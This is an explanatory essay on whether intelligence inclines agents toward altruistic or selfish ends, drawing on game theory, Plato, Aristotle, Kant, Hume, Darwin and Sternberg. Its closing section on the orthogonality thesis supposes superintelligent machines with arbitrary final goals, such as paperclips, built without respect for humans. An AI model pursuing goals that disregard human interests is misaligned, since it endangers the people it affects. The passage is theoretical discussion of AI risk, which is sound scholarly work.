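# Altruistic and selfish uses of intelligence, and whether intelligence can tell them apart

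## What do "intelligence", "altruistic" and "selfish" mean?

An agent can use its intelligence to benefit others or only itself. Philosophers since Plato have argued over whether intelligence itself inclines an agent towards one of these uses or only helps it get more of what it already wants. Psychologists and computer scientists now also look for evidence in studies of people and of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

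Altruistic and selfish uses of intelligence may involve the same skill. Suppose an accountant finds a gap in the tax code that saves a children's charity $40,000, then uses the same gap on her own return the next day. She reads the same statutes, does the same sums and takes the same care both times. A colleague who saw only her working papers, with no names on them, could not tell which job was which. Whether this example holds for intelligence generally depends largely on what the word covers. "Altruistic" and "selfish" also need careful definition, because biologists, economists and philosophers use them to mean quite different things.

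### Intelligence

The accountant has instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding and carrying out effective means to an end, whatever the end is. Most writers on artificial intelligence use the word "intelligence" this way. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) cite a definition that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from over 70 earlier ones. On this definition, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", with no restriction on what the goals are.

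Having the skill differs from using it. Philosophers call a person instrumentally rational when she actually takes suitable means to her ends, like the smoker in Way's *Instrumental Rationality* who decides to quit and therefore stops buying cigarettes. Consistently taking suitable means does not by itself show that a person is doing what she ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will start one. If he intends to press it, his intentions fit his desires and beliefs perfectly. On a desire-based theory, which derives what a person ought to do from his own strongest desires, he ought to press the button. On a value-based theory, which holds that ends must be worth pursuing independently of anyone's desires, presumably he ought not. Both theories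 are compatible with the madman being coherent, so his coherence does not show which is right.

Psychologists who study IQ use "intelligence" differently, to mean a general capability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn quickly. Their main evidence for it is that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on all the others, even very different ones, as Charles Spearman discovered in 1904. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies and found that every one had a general component, usually written *g*, that accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance. People's ranking is also stable, with scores at age 11 correlating at between 0.6 and 0.7 with scores at about 80. Nobody yet knows what causes *g*, and Deary and colleagues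 warn that the tests leave out many ways in which people differ.

Project Syndicate's *Rationality versus Intelligence* lists "adopting appropriate goals" among the rational capacities that intelligence tests do not measure. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, the tests do not assess instrumental rationality either. A finding that people with high IQs are more or less generous would therefore concern only the abilities the tests measure, and would not show where careful thought about one's own goals leads.

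That kind of thinking requires a broader ability to reflect on anything, including one's own goals. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, but that term is easily confused with *g*, so "reflective intelligence" is a safer name. They imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program that works out that it could win by bribing its human opponent, but never considers that winning by superior play would be more honourable, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a small child, however, may decide that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe a similar capacity to resolve by reflection what one is to do.

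Reflective intelligence, the power to examine one's ends, is not the same as Aristotle's practical wisdom, which is good deliberation about how to live. Aristotle holds that nobody can have practical wisdom without good character, but reflective intelligence does not by definition include examining one's ends well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the instrumental sense of intelligence in his orthogonality thesis, which claims that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (something wanted for its own sake).

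### Altruism

In the sense that matters most here, an act is altruistic when its motive is to benefit someone else for that person's sake. An altruistic act need not involve sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and calls the box office so that somebody else can have the seat. He loses nothing by doing so. An altruistic act can also have a self-interested motive. A driver may slow down near children because she cares about them and also because she fears prosecution. One motive is altruistic and the other is self-interested, so her caution is both.

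Not everyone accepts the second point. In *Altruism across disciplines*, Clavien and Chapuisat (2012) reserve the term "psychological altruism" for actions that result only from motives directed at others' welfare, which would exclude the driver. The looser definition seems more workable for asking what a person uses her intelligence for, because we only need to find that another's good is among the ends she reasons from. Under the strict definition, we would have to prove that she has no self-directed motive, even an unconscious one, and Clavien and Chapuisat doubt that anyone will ever prove this.

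Experimental economists often avoid the problem by defining altruism as behaviour. An act counts if it benefits others at the agent's expense and the agent has no foreseeable way to recover the loss. In laboratory games, many people pay out of their own winnings to fine a player who has treated others unfairly, which economists call "altruistic punishment". As Clavien and Chapuisat point out, the punishers mostly seem to want the satisfaction of seeing the offender pay, so their behaviour is altruistic in the economists' sense even though their motive looks like revenge. "Prosocial behaviour" is a wider and safer term for conduct that benefits others, whatever its motive. It covers the punisher, the driver, and a baker who sells good bread purely for profit.

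In biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an organism behaves altruistically when it lowers its own reproductive fitness, measured in offspring, and raises that of others, whether or not it intends to help. The standard example is the honeybee worker, which typically leaves no offspring and spends its life rearing the queen's. By contrast, a mother who nurses her sick son for his sake has a clearly altruistic motive, but keeping him alive may well raise her own fitness. We therefore can't infer anyone's motives directly from an evolutionary explanation of the bee's behavior.

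### Egoism

"Egoism" covers one claim about how people do behave and two about how they ought to. Psychological egoism is the factual claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. If it were true, the accountant's work for the charity would ultimately be aimed at her own welfare, and human intelligence would have no altruistic uses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) gives the usual counterexample to the view that people always act selfishly: a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. An egoist can reply that the soldier did what he most wanted to do. But a soldier who pushed a comrade onto the grenade to save himself also did what he most wanted, so a theory that calls both men selfish for that reason can't distinguish between them. A better reply is that the first soldier wanted to escape years of guilt. That may be true of some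 soldiers, but the egoist has to show that it is true of every soldier who makes this sacrifice.

The psychologist Daniel Batson tested replies of this sort one at a time by raising people's empathy for someone in need and then removing the supposed selfish reason for helping. People helped just as much when they could easily escape the distressing sight, or when they believed that nobody would know. Their mood afterwards depended on whether the person still needed help, regardless of who had helped. Somebody may yet devise an egoistic hypothesis that fits all these results, but the experiments count heavily against psychological egoism. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's weaker version is much more plausible. It holds that people act unselfishly only rarely, and mostly when doing so requires little sacrifice or helps those close to them.

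Ethical egoism and rational egoism are both views about how a person should act, but only the first is a moral view. Ethical egoism holds that a person *morally* ought to do whatever is best for herself, while rational egoism holds that this is what she has most reason to do.

People easily confuse rational egoism with instrumental rationality, for example when they say that the smart thing is to look after yourself. The two can conflict. Suppose a woman cares more about famine victims than about her own comfort, and gives them her savings. On the instrumental theory she acted rationally, since the gift best satisfies her preferences overall. A rational egoist must say that she made a mistake, unless the gift left her better off. So the rational egoist needs an argument about which ends to have, and skill at choosing means does not provide one. Kraut (1998) explains in *Egoism and altruism*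 that some ancient philosophers held a different form of egoism, on which a person's good consists largely or wholly in acting virtuously. An egoist of this kind can pursue her own good and still treat other people well.

### Altruistic is not the same as right

"Selfish" here means aiming at one's own good and valuing others only as a means to it. People usually use "selfish" to criticize and "altruistic" to praise, but both uses are misleading.

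An altruistic act can be wrong. A fanatic might blow himself up in a crowded market because he believes that the attack will free his people, expecting no reward in this life or another. He gives up everything for what he sees as the good of others, but he commits mass murder. More commonly, a man presses a useless remedy on a sick friend out of real concern and makes her worse. His motive is partly admirable, but he ought not to have done it. An act can also be right without being altruistic. Somebody who returns a borrowed book on time because she promised to need not be thinking about the lender's welfare.

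Acting only in one's own interest need not be wrong. A woman who has a tooth filled or saves for her old age may be thinking only of herself, but she wrongs no one. Even when interests compete, most people think she may keep her job if another applicant would gain slightly more from it. But it would be wrong to give others no weight when their claims are strong, for instance by letting a stranger drown to keep a sleeve dry.

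*Altruism as a Thick Concept* (Schefczyk and Peacock, 2010) argues that purely descriptive definitions of "altruism" miss part of what people mean by the word, because it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "brave" do. This is a plausible account of ordinary usage, and it explains why "altruistic bomber" sounds wrong. But if the word implies approval, nobody can find out whether an act was altruistic without first deciding something about its merits, whereas a descriptive definition lets us answer the two questions separately.

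### Two games

Much of the evidence on selfish and altruistic conduct comes from simple games played for points or money. In a public goods game, contributing to a shared pot helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off. For example, four players might each start with 20 points. Each player decides once, without knowing the others' choices, whether to put all 20 points in the pot or keep them. The experimenter then doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four players, including any who kept their points.

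| Players who give | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 40 | – |

Each point put in the pot becomes two, and each of the four players receives half a point of that. A giver therefore loses half a point for every point she puts in, whatever the others do, while the other three gain one and a half points between them. If everyone gives, everyone ends with 40, twice what they get if everyone keeps. But a player who keeps while the other three give ends with 50, and the others end with 30 each.

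How a player who calculates well should play depends on what she wants. Suppose she values a point in anyone else's hands at a fraction *w* of a point in her own. Giving is worthwhile for her when 1.5*w* is greater than 0.5, which means when *w* is above one third. A selfish player with a *w* of zero and a player with a *w* of one half can both do the arithmetic correctly, and the first will keep everything while the second gives everything.

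The prisoner's dilemma is a similar problem for two players. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player defects, because 5 is better than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 is better than 0 if the other defects. Two selfish players therefore get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

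A player who has some concern for the other player may act in a way few people would call friendly, defecting against a cooperator but cooperating with a defector. Cooperating with a cooperator loses the player 2 points and gains the partner 3, so it requires a *w* above two thirds. Cooperating with a defector loses the player 1 point and gains the partner 4, so it requires only a *w* above one quarter. A player with a *w* of one half would therefore cooperate only with a defector.

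All this assumes that the players meet only once. If they expect to meet again, a selfish player may have reason to cooperate. Clavien and Chapuisat note that people may also bring into the laboratory a habit of generosity that wins them friends in ordinary life. A gift to the pot is prosocial behaviour, but its motive need not be altruistic. Keeping the points is ambiguous too, since a player may take her 50 points and send the money to a hospital.

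### Recognising, judging and being moved

The question of whether intelligence favours altruism can mean any of three things: whether intelligence can *recognise* which of its uses is altruistic, whether it can *judge* which use is right, and whether that judgement would *move* the agent to act. Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the next.

Knowing whom an act is for does not settle whether it is right. The accountant knows that Monday's saving was for the children and Tuesday's was for her, but she may still have no idea whether she should have used the loophole on either day. The lost tax might have paid for a clinic that needed the money more than the charity did, or it might be fair for anyone to use what the law allows. A confidence trickster who picks out generous people to rob may recognise altruism better than most honest people do, yet never ask himself what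 is right.

Suppose the accountant thinks it over and concludes that she ought to pay her own tax in full. She may still use the loophole. Perhaps her will is weak, and she regrets it as she signs. Or perhaps she is an amoralist, someone who can say correctly what morality requires but is not moved by it. Philosophers disagree about how far people's motives can depart from their moral judgements. According to Müller and Cannon, Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better insight into what is moral and a stronger motive to do it, and Hume denied this. Ordinary practice gives Hume some support, because people sometimes still judge that a man acted wrongly after learning that nothing could have moved him to act otherwise. But deliberation often does move people, and Wallace and Kiesewetter count this among the things that make practical reason practical.

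People can also act without making any judgement. A boy who sees that a classmate has no lunch may hand over half his sandwich before asking himself whether he should.

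## Is cleverness the same as wisdom?

The accountant's skill worked equally well for the charity and for her own gain. Plato and Aristotle knew of abilities like hers and did not think they amounted to wisdom. They thought a wise person also knows which goals are worth pursuing, and Aristotle argued that only a good person can know this. If he was right, at least one kind of intelligence cannot be used as readily for bad ends as for good ones.

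### Plato's expert liar

In Plato's *Lesser Hippias* (also called *Hippias Minor*), Socrates questions Hippias, a travelling teacher who holds that the truthful man and the liar are opposites, like Homer's Achilles and Odysseus. Suppose, Socrates says, someone asked Hippias what 3 times 700 is. Hippias, an expert calculator, could reliably give either the true answer or a false one, whereas an ignorant man trying to lie might say 2,100 by accident. So the person best able to tell the truth about sums is also the person best able to lie about them. The same holds in geometry and astronomy, and Hippias cannot name an exception.

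Socrates then reaches a much stranger conclusion, that the man who does wrong willingly, "if there be such a man", is the good man. He reasons that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who cannot help it, and that an archer who misses on purpose has a better mind for archery than one who misses by accident. If justice too is a power or a kind of knowledge, the soul that has more of it is more just, and also better able to do wrong deliberately. Hippias refuses to accept the conclusion, and Socrates admits that he cannot agree with himself either.

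The argument about sums is correct about ability. But as Aristotle objects in the *Metaphysics*, people call a man a liar because of what he chooses to say, not what he could say. The argument about justice goes wrong in a similar way. Anyone who can run fast is a good runner, even on a day when she dawdles, but a judge who can weigh evidence perfectly is not just if he takes bribes.

Jozef Müller's *Practical and Productive Thinking in Aristotle* (2018) explains that, for Aristotle, a power that does not involve reason always has the same effect, but a craft can produce opposite effects. A doctor who knows what health depends on also knows how to ruin it. She cannot do both at once, so a desire or a decision has to determine which she does. Yet Aristotle also thinks that each craft has a proper product. Being a doctor is enough to explain why she heals someone, but we need a further reason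 to explain why she poisons someone.

Medicine has a proper use because health is part of what makes it medicine. Instrumental intelligence has no comparable goal built into it, so the example of medicine doesn't show that intelligence has a proper use too. A doctor's cleverness can explain why a cure or a poisoning worked, but not why she chose to cure or poison the patient.

Plato's *Republic* describes a clever rogue who sees very well how to get what he wants and is "mischievous in proportion to his cleverness". Socrates says the man's sight is keen but directed at the wrong things. He compares the man's appetites for food, drink and similar pleasures to lead weights that pull his gaze down. If someone had cut them away when he was young, he would have used the same faculty to see the truth just as keenly.

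On this account, early training of the desires turns a soul round, and a clever rogue is no closer to turning than a dull one. But harm does not rise as neatly with cleverness as the account suggests. A clever burglar may do less harm than a stupid one, because he comes when the family is away and doesn't need to hurt anyone. Cleverness increases what he can do, but how much harm he does also depends on what he wants. The comparison with sight is limited too, because a person can think about his own aims, while an eye cannot inspect where it points.

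### Virtue as knowledge

Socrates' cautious phrase "if there be such a man" leaves a way out of the puzzle. Perhaps nobody does wrong willingly, because anyone who really knew what was good would do it. Virtue would then be a kind of knowledge, and vice a kind of ignorance.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates lists good qualities of the soul, among them courage, memory and intelligence, and observes that they benefit or harm their owner depending on whether wisdom guides them. Courage without sense, for example, is mere boldness and gets a man hurt. Since virtue is always beneficial, he concludes that it must be wisdom, either wholly or in part.

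Benjamin Jowett's version of the *Meno* has "quickness of apprehension" where this translation has "intelligence", and his phrase is close to one of the things psychologists mean by intelligence. Socrates therefore treats quick learning as something that needs guidance rather than a source of it.

Wisdom has to be different in kind from everything else on Socrates' list. If people could misuse wisdom, something else would have to guide it, and that would be what he was looking for. But he does not show that people have any ability they cannot misuse. He instead doubts that virtue is knowledge because people could then teach it, and he has never managed to find a teacher. This is a weak reason. The sophist Protagoras had already pointed out that nobody can name the teachers of Greek either, because children learn it from everyone around them.

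That reply comes from Plato's *Protagoras*, in which Socrates also argues against the common opinion that a man can know what is best and still give way to anger or pleasure. Socrates answers that such a man has miscalculated, because pleasures and pains look larger when they are close, as objects do. Suppose that drinking tonight would bring a man 4 units of pleasure and 7 units of pain tomorrow, but the pain looks like 3 from a day away. He drinks, because 4 is more than 3, and ends up 3 units worse off. According to Plato, "a knowledge of measurement" that corrects for distance would save him.

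Whether or not Socrates is right about the drinker, the man is measuring his own pleasures and pains. Someone who weighed these perfectly might be sober, thrifty and completely selfish. The argument in the *Meno* has the same gap, since wisdom there makes a person's qualities benefit the person who has them. Knowing one's own good leads one to treat others well only if their welfare, or one's own decency towards them, is part of that good. Many ancient philosophers believed that it is, but neither argument establishes this.

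### Aristotle's argument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle uses "cleverness" (*deinotes*) for the morally neutral ability to achieve whatever goal we set ourselves. He distinguishes it from practical wisdom in Book VI, chapter 12, while answering a sceptic who asks what practical wisdom is for. The sceptic argues that a good man already does what is right, and that anyone else could take advice, as sick people obey a doctor without studying medicine.

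Aristotle begins his answer by pointing out that a man can do just acts without being just, for instance if he obeys the law unwillingly. A good man chooses such acts for their own sake. Virtue makes his choice right, but he needs another ability to work out the steps and take them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Cleverness is the ability to reach any end one has set, whether noble or bad.
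2. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing.
3. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is best.
4. Only a good person sees the true premise, because vice deceives people about it.
5. Therefore nobody can be practically wise without being good.

Suppose two guardians each manage an orphan's inheritance. One starts from the premise that the best thing is for the girl to be well provided for, the other that the best thing is to be rich. Both choose sound investments, keep careful books and know which relatives are likely to ask questions. The second guardian moves the money into his own account so slowly that nobody notices. His only mistake is his first premise. In Aristotle's terms, he is clever but not practically wise. One translator calls his ability "mere smartness", and *Of the uses of wisdom and prudence*, another English version of the chapter,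 calls it "the power of the villain".

In the thirteenth chapter Aristotle argues the converse, that full virtue requires practical wisdom. Some people are brave or kind by nature, as children and animals can be, but without understanding they do damage. Aristotle compares them to a man who cannot see and whose strength makes him fall harder. The man who pressed a useless remedy on his sick friend had this sort of kindness. *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, a reading of the twelfth chapter, states the combined result that a person has practical wisdom if and only if she has virtue of character.

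None of this shows that cleverness depends on virtue, and the first step of the argument implies that it doesn't. The conclusion about practical wisdom rests on two claims of different kinds. The first, that practical wisdom must start from a true view of what is best, is mostly a decision about how to use the word "wisdom". Aristotle can reserve the word for reasoning that starts from such a view, but the dishonest guardian can ignore this because he never wanted to be called wise.

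The other claim, that vice stops people from seeing what is best, is about how minds work, and it could be false. It is partly true, because a man who has cheated for years may sincerely come to regard honest people as fools, and greed can make a weak excuse look like a good reason. But some wrongdoers seem to see clearly that what they do is wrong. A swindler may know that robbing widows is vile and hide it for that reason.

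Aristotle allows that a person who is not good can still have the right starting point. In Book VII he describes the weak-willed man, who keeps the right view of what is best but acts against it. Aristotle says this man lacks practical wisdom, but his reason is that practical wisdom requires acting on what one knows. So the fourth step holds at most for settled vice.

Aristotle calls a person practically wise only if she judges correctly and acts on her judgement, so the argument gives no reason to expect that a very intelligent agent will become practically wise. If vice blinds people, the dishonest guardian has missed a truth, and that is a real defect in his thinking. But he could have this defect and still outwit everyone he meets.

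### Whether Aristotle's reason chooses ends

Aristotle also writes that virtue gives a person the right target, and practical wisdom the right way of reaching it. Many scholars read this as an early version of the view, associated with Hume, that reason only finds ways to satisfy desires a person already has. The honest guardian would then owe her good end to her upbringing, and the dishonest one could not have reasoned his way to such an end. Jozef Müller quotes a passage from the *Eudemian Ethics* that fits this reading. In it, Aristotle says that nobody deliberates about the end, and that people deliberating about going to war already have something they would fight for.

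*Reason in Action in Aristotle* argues against the Humean reading, partly on grammatical grounds. A writer can give two things different jobs without meaning that either works alone. For example, someone can say that the amygdala regulates complex emotions like fear, while the hypothalamus regulates more primal ones like hunger, and still know that the two depend on each other. Aristotle uses the same sentence form when he writes that virtue makes a decision correct. He soon adds that no decision is correct without practical wisdom, so he cannot mean that virtue does this alone.

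The more serious objection to the Humean reading is that it doesn't answer the sceptic. If practical wisdom were only skill at finding means to an end, a well-meaning person could rely on an adviser for it, just as patients rely on a doctor. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* proposes that practical wisdom also governs how a person carries out her decision. She has to do the fine act because she understands what is fine about it, and an adviser can't do that for her.

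This seems right about advice. A woman who returns a deposit only because her lawyer told her to has not acted as a just person would. But it does not settle where a just person's understanding of what is fine comes from, and a Humean can answer that she gets it from her upbringing and uses reason only to apply it. Müller himself ties practical thinking closely to desire. It starts from something the thinker wants, so it cannot be separated from her in the way that instructions for making a shoe can, since those are valid even for someone who doesn't want a shoe.

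This dispute matters less to the choice between altruistic and selfish uses than one might expect, because on either reading, making the dishonest guardian cleverer would not make him honest. If reason only finds means, his character sets his end. If reason also grasps ends, it grasps the right ones only in a person of good character.

### Kant's scoundrel

Immanuel Kant opens his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. Understanding, wit, judgement and other mental talents are useful for many purposes, but they can become extremely harmful if the person using them has a bad will. He says the same of self-control and calm reflection, which ancient writers had praised without reservation. Coolness, he says, makes a scoundrel far more dangerous and also more abominable in our eyes.

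Kant's list is much like the one in the *Meno*, but Socrates puts wisdom in charge of the other qualities and Kant puts the will in charge. Kant's claim that coolness makes a scoundrel more dangerous is factual and usually true, although a burglar who waits for an empty house is an exception. His claim that it also makes the scoundrel more abominable is a moral judgement, so it needs different support. If one man injures his brother in a sudden rage and another plans the same injury for a month, most people think worse of the planner, because he had every opportunity to see what he was doing and stop. Hippias made a similar point when he told Socrates that the law punishes deliberate wrongs more severely. Intelligence can therefore make a wrong act worse even when it does not increase the damage, because it removes an excuse.

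Kant distinguishes talents of mind from practical reason, through which he thinks each person can know what duty requires and be moved to do it. He therefore does not conclude that reason as a whole is neutral. The scoundrel has plenty of talent but disregards practical reason. Kant also thinks that moral judgement doesn't take unusual talent, since in his view ordinary people need no philosophy to know how to be honest.

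A good will is also different from altruism. Kant describes a cheerful man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy, and denies that such help has moral worth. He contrasts it with help the same man might give from duty alone, after grief had deadened his sympathy. The cheerful help may well be more altruistic, even though only the dutiful help shows a good will.

### Sternberg's two kinds of giftedness

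Since the 1990s, the psychologist Robert Sternberg has argued that IQ tests leave out wisdom, which he defines as using intelligence, creativity and knowledge for a common good. In his account, a wise person balances her own interests against those of other people and of wider institutions, over the short and long term. By this definition, the dishonest guardian is intelligent but not wise.

As with Aristotle, wisdom serves good ends only because it is defined that way, and the definition does not predict how many intelligent people will be wise. It also requires someone to say what the common good is. Two engineers may each balance everyone's interests carefully and still disagree about a dam that would power a city and flood a village.

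More recently, Sternberg (2021), in *Transformational vs. Transactional Deployment of Intelligence*, set aside how to measure intelligence and sorted gifted people by how they use it. Transactionally gifted people use their abilities to earn good grades, prestigious jobs, high incomes and other rewards for themselves and people who matter to them. Transformationally gifted people try to make the world better. They don't mind being rewarded, but they aren't driven by rewards. Sternberg does not regard these types as fixed. Transformational people act transactionally when they need to, though transactional people rarely or never notice chances to act otherwise. According to the abstract of his earlier article *Transformational giftedness* (2020), nobody is born with either kind of giftedness, and people develop it through school, home and their own attitudes.

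Much of Sternberg's evidence concerns political leaders. Every senator and 95% of representatives in the 116th United States Congress had at least a bachelor's degree. Yet when Sternberg wrote, that Congress had enacted only 252 laws, the fewest since his source's records began in 1973. He also cites a study of 228 countries between 1875 and 2004 by Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu. They found that having a college-educated leader did not bring a country higher output, less inequality, lower unemployment, fewer strikes or fewer military conflicts. Sternberg claims that intelligence "provides no protection whatsoever against foolishness".

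The evidence does not support such a strong claim. A degree records schooling and is only a rough guide to intelligence, even if each year of education adds about 1.9 IQ points, as Sternberg reports. The count of laws came from a Congress that had not finished its term and whose two chambers were controlled by different parties, and it does not measure the quality of the laws. Carnes and Lupu's finding is stronger evidence because they compared many leaders, but it is also about education rather than intelligence. None of this evidence shows whether a leader was trying to serve the public or himself.

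A reviewer of Sternberg's article objected that the distinction lacked scientific evidence. Sternberg replied that he was describing uses of intelligence, not kinds of it, so nobody needs a laboratory or a brain scan to confirm the difference. Anyone can see that Gandhi and Martin Luther King used their minds differently from people who churn financial derivatives on Wall Street.

He is right that people put intelligence to different uses, and that no experiment is needed to show this. But he does need evidence for his claim that transactional people rarely notice other opportunities, and for his account of how the two kinds develop. Public careers are also a poor guide to motive, since a derivatives trader may give most of her salary to malaria clinics and a celebrated reformer may mainly want fame.

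Later work has mostly extended the scheme. *Beyond Transformational Giftedness*, which Sternberg wrote with colleagues, calls his original version an excellent start with some elements missing, and distinguishes people who transform themselves from people who transform others. *A Theory of Moral Giftedness* (2026) defines moral giftedness as a very high level of the knowledge, abilities and attitudes needed to apply universal principles of right and wrong. Including attitudes in the definition, like Aristotle's requirement of good character, rules out somebody who understands the principles perfectly but does not care about them.

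*The Transformational Potential of Hidden Creativity* applies Sternberg's categories to creative work and asserts that most people create for reward or perhaps for their own development. Psychologists would need a reliable measure to test this claim. Sternberg has published a preliminary questionnaire, which he says has not been validated. It asks young people to describe their dream life in 25 years, to design an app and explain its purpose, and to say what they could do about a major world problem. Judges rate each answer from 1 to 5 for how transformational it is.

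Even with a well-tested version, people who better understand what a generous answer looks like would be better able to fake one, a problem that Hippias might have recognised. For example, a seventeen-year-old who wants a scholarship can guess that the judges will prefer an app that finds clean water to one that finds cheap trainers.

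## Can intelligence choose ends, or only serve them?

Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle's practical reason chooses ends. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued explicitly that reasoning alone, however good, cannot give anyone an end or take one away. If he was right, people's final goals do not come from their intelligence, and intelligence itself does not favour altruistic goals over selfish ones.

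### Hume on reason and desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume tries to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and never opposes a "passion", his word for any desire or emotion.

Hume starts from what reason does. It works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and it learns from experience what causes what. Arithmetic alone moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will settle a debt. Knowledge of causes moves people only if they care about one of the things it connects. Suppose a gardener and her neighbour both read that slugs drown in dishes of beer. The gardener puts out beer because she wants to save her lettuces. The neighbour grows nothing, so the same fact doesn't move him to act.

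Hume argues that only an opposing impulse can hold a desire back, and that anything able to supply one could also start an action by itself. Since reason can't start an action, it can't hold back a desire either. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argues that passions cannot conflict with truth, because only something that represents the world can, and he thinks passions represent nothing. He says his anger no more refers to anything else than his being over five feet tall does. This is hard to believe, since people are nearly always angry at someone about something. But Hume could rely on a weaker premise, that a passion can be about something without being true or false. A farmer's wish for rain is about the rain, but a dry day would disappoint the farmer without making the wish false.

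Hume still allows people to loosely call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a false belief or leads them to choose means that will not work. Someone may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but stop once he is convinced that it isn't. Even then, Hume says, the fault lay in the judgement and not in the desire.

Even if intelligence only serves ends, it can change what people do. A landlord who turns away tenants from the next valley because he thinks they never pay may relent after reading in the rent books that they do. A woman who sends money every month to an orphan may stop when she discovers that the orphan doesn't exist. He still wants his rent, and she still wants to help a child. But if the landlord turns those tenants away because he dislikes people from the next valley, the rent books will not change his mind.

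Reasoning cannot show that a final want is mistaken unless the want rests on a false belief. Hume writes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". He says the same of an equally extreme sacrifice, choosing his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest discomfort, and of preferring his own lesser good to his greater. Hume therefore gives no support to the rational egoist, who would call both of the last two choices mistakes.

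People often feel as if reason were restraining them. A father about to shout at his son may stop and think about what would be best for the boy. On Hume's account, the father's concern is also a desire, but one so calm that he mistakes it for reason. Hume thinks kindness to children and benevolence can be this calm, but so can resentment, so a man who has cooled down may be acting on a settled grudge.

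Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, extends the argument to morality. He argues that moral judgements influence what people do and reason alone cannot, so people do not get their moral judgements from reason alone. According to Pomona College's *Hume on Reason and Morality* (2023), he then argues that people tell virtue from vice by how they feel when they think about someone's character or actions.

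This extension, unlike the argument about desire, needs the premise that moral judgements motivate the people who make them. If amoralists exist, they make moral judgements that don't motivate them. One could then accept everything Hume says about desire and still hold that reason discovers what is right, even if the discovery wouldn't motivate some people. Both arguments also depend on his description of reason as the discovery of truths and connections. If there are truths about which ends are worth having, reason might discover those too.

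### Darwin's hive bees

Hume's argument does not explain why people have the final wants they do. Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), traced the wants behind conscience to social instincts. He argued that a social animal that became as intelligent as a human would not necessarily acquire "exactly the same moral sense as ours". If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Darwin believed that such creatures would still have a conscience, which would presumably trouble them if they let a brother live.

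Darwin's example weakens the feeling that any clear-headed creature would see that killing a brother is wrong. His imagined bee could know every fact about the brother that a human sister would know, including that he wants to live, and feel no reluctance to kill him. But a thought experiment cannot prove that instinct decides what a conscience demands.

Darwin also thought that intellect changes what people do with their instincts. In *Darwin On Moral Intelligence*, di Norcia quotes his view that an animal with well-marked social instincts "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect came close to ours. Darwin believed that as people's intellect grew, they traced the more distant effects of their actions, rejected harmful customs and extended their sympathy to all races and finally to animals.

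These claims are compatible with the example of the bees, because in both cases intellect works on instincts that an animal already has. A man who pities his neighbours may come to pity foreigners once he learns that they suffer in the same way, but the same knowledge may not affect a man who pities nobody. Darwin's history is hard to test, since trade, travel and law spread over the same centuries and may have caused much of the change.

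### The orthogonality thesis

Hume wrote about human beings, but the orthogonality thesis covers every possible mind. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures a graph with instrumental intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Nearly every point represents an agent that could in principle exist. One brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, while an equally brilliant one might want to relieve suffering.

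Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can alter itself may not stay intelligent for long. He adds that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible but hard to build, so engineers who knew how to make a superintelligent machine might not know how to make it respect human beings.

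Bostrom avoids claims about rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still plan his week with great skill.

The thesis can also hold if Hume is wrong and some beliefs motivate people without any desire. An agent might have desires strong enough to override that motivation, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

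Armstrong defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but says that, "taken literally", it is false. An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient could hardly become or remain highly intelligent, and an agent that took twenty years to check what its goal was could not function. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

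Armstrong supports the thesis by asking what someone who denies it must believe. If the goal is to cover the world in paperclips, they must believe that no efficient agent could have it, even if a whole society spent a million years and vast resources trying to build one. They must also believe that a rich society that badly wanted the paperclips could not pursue them effectively itself. He thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature. People have organised genocides with great administrative skill, which supports his view.

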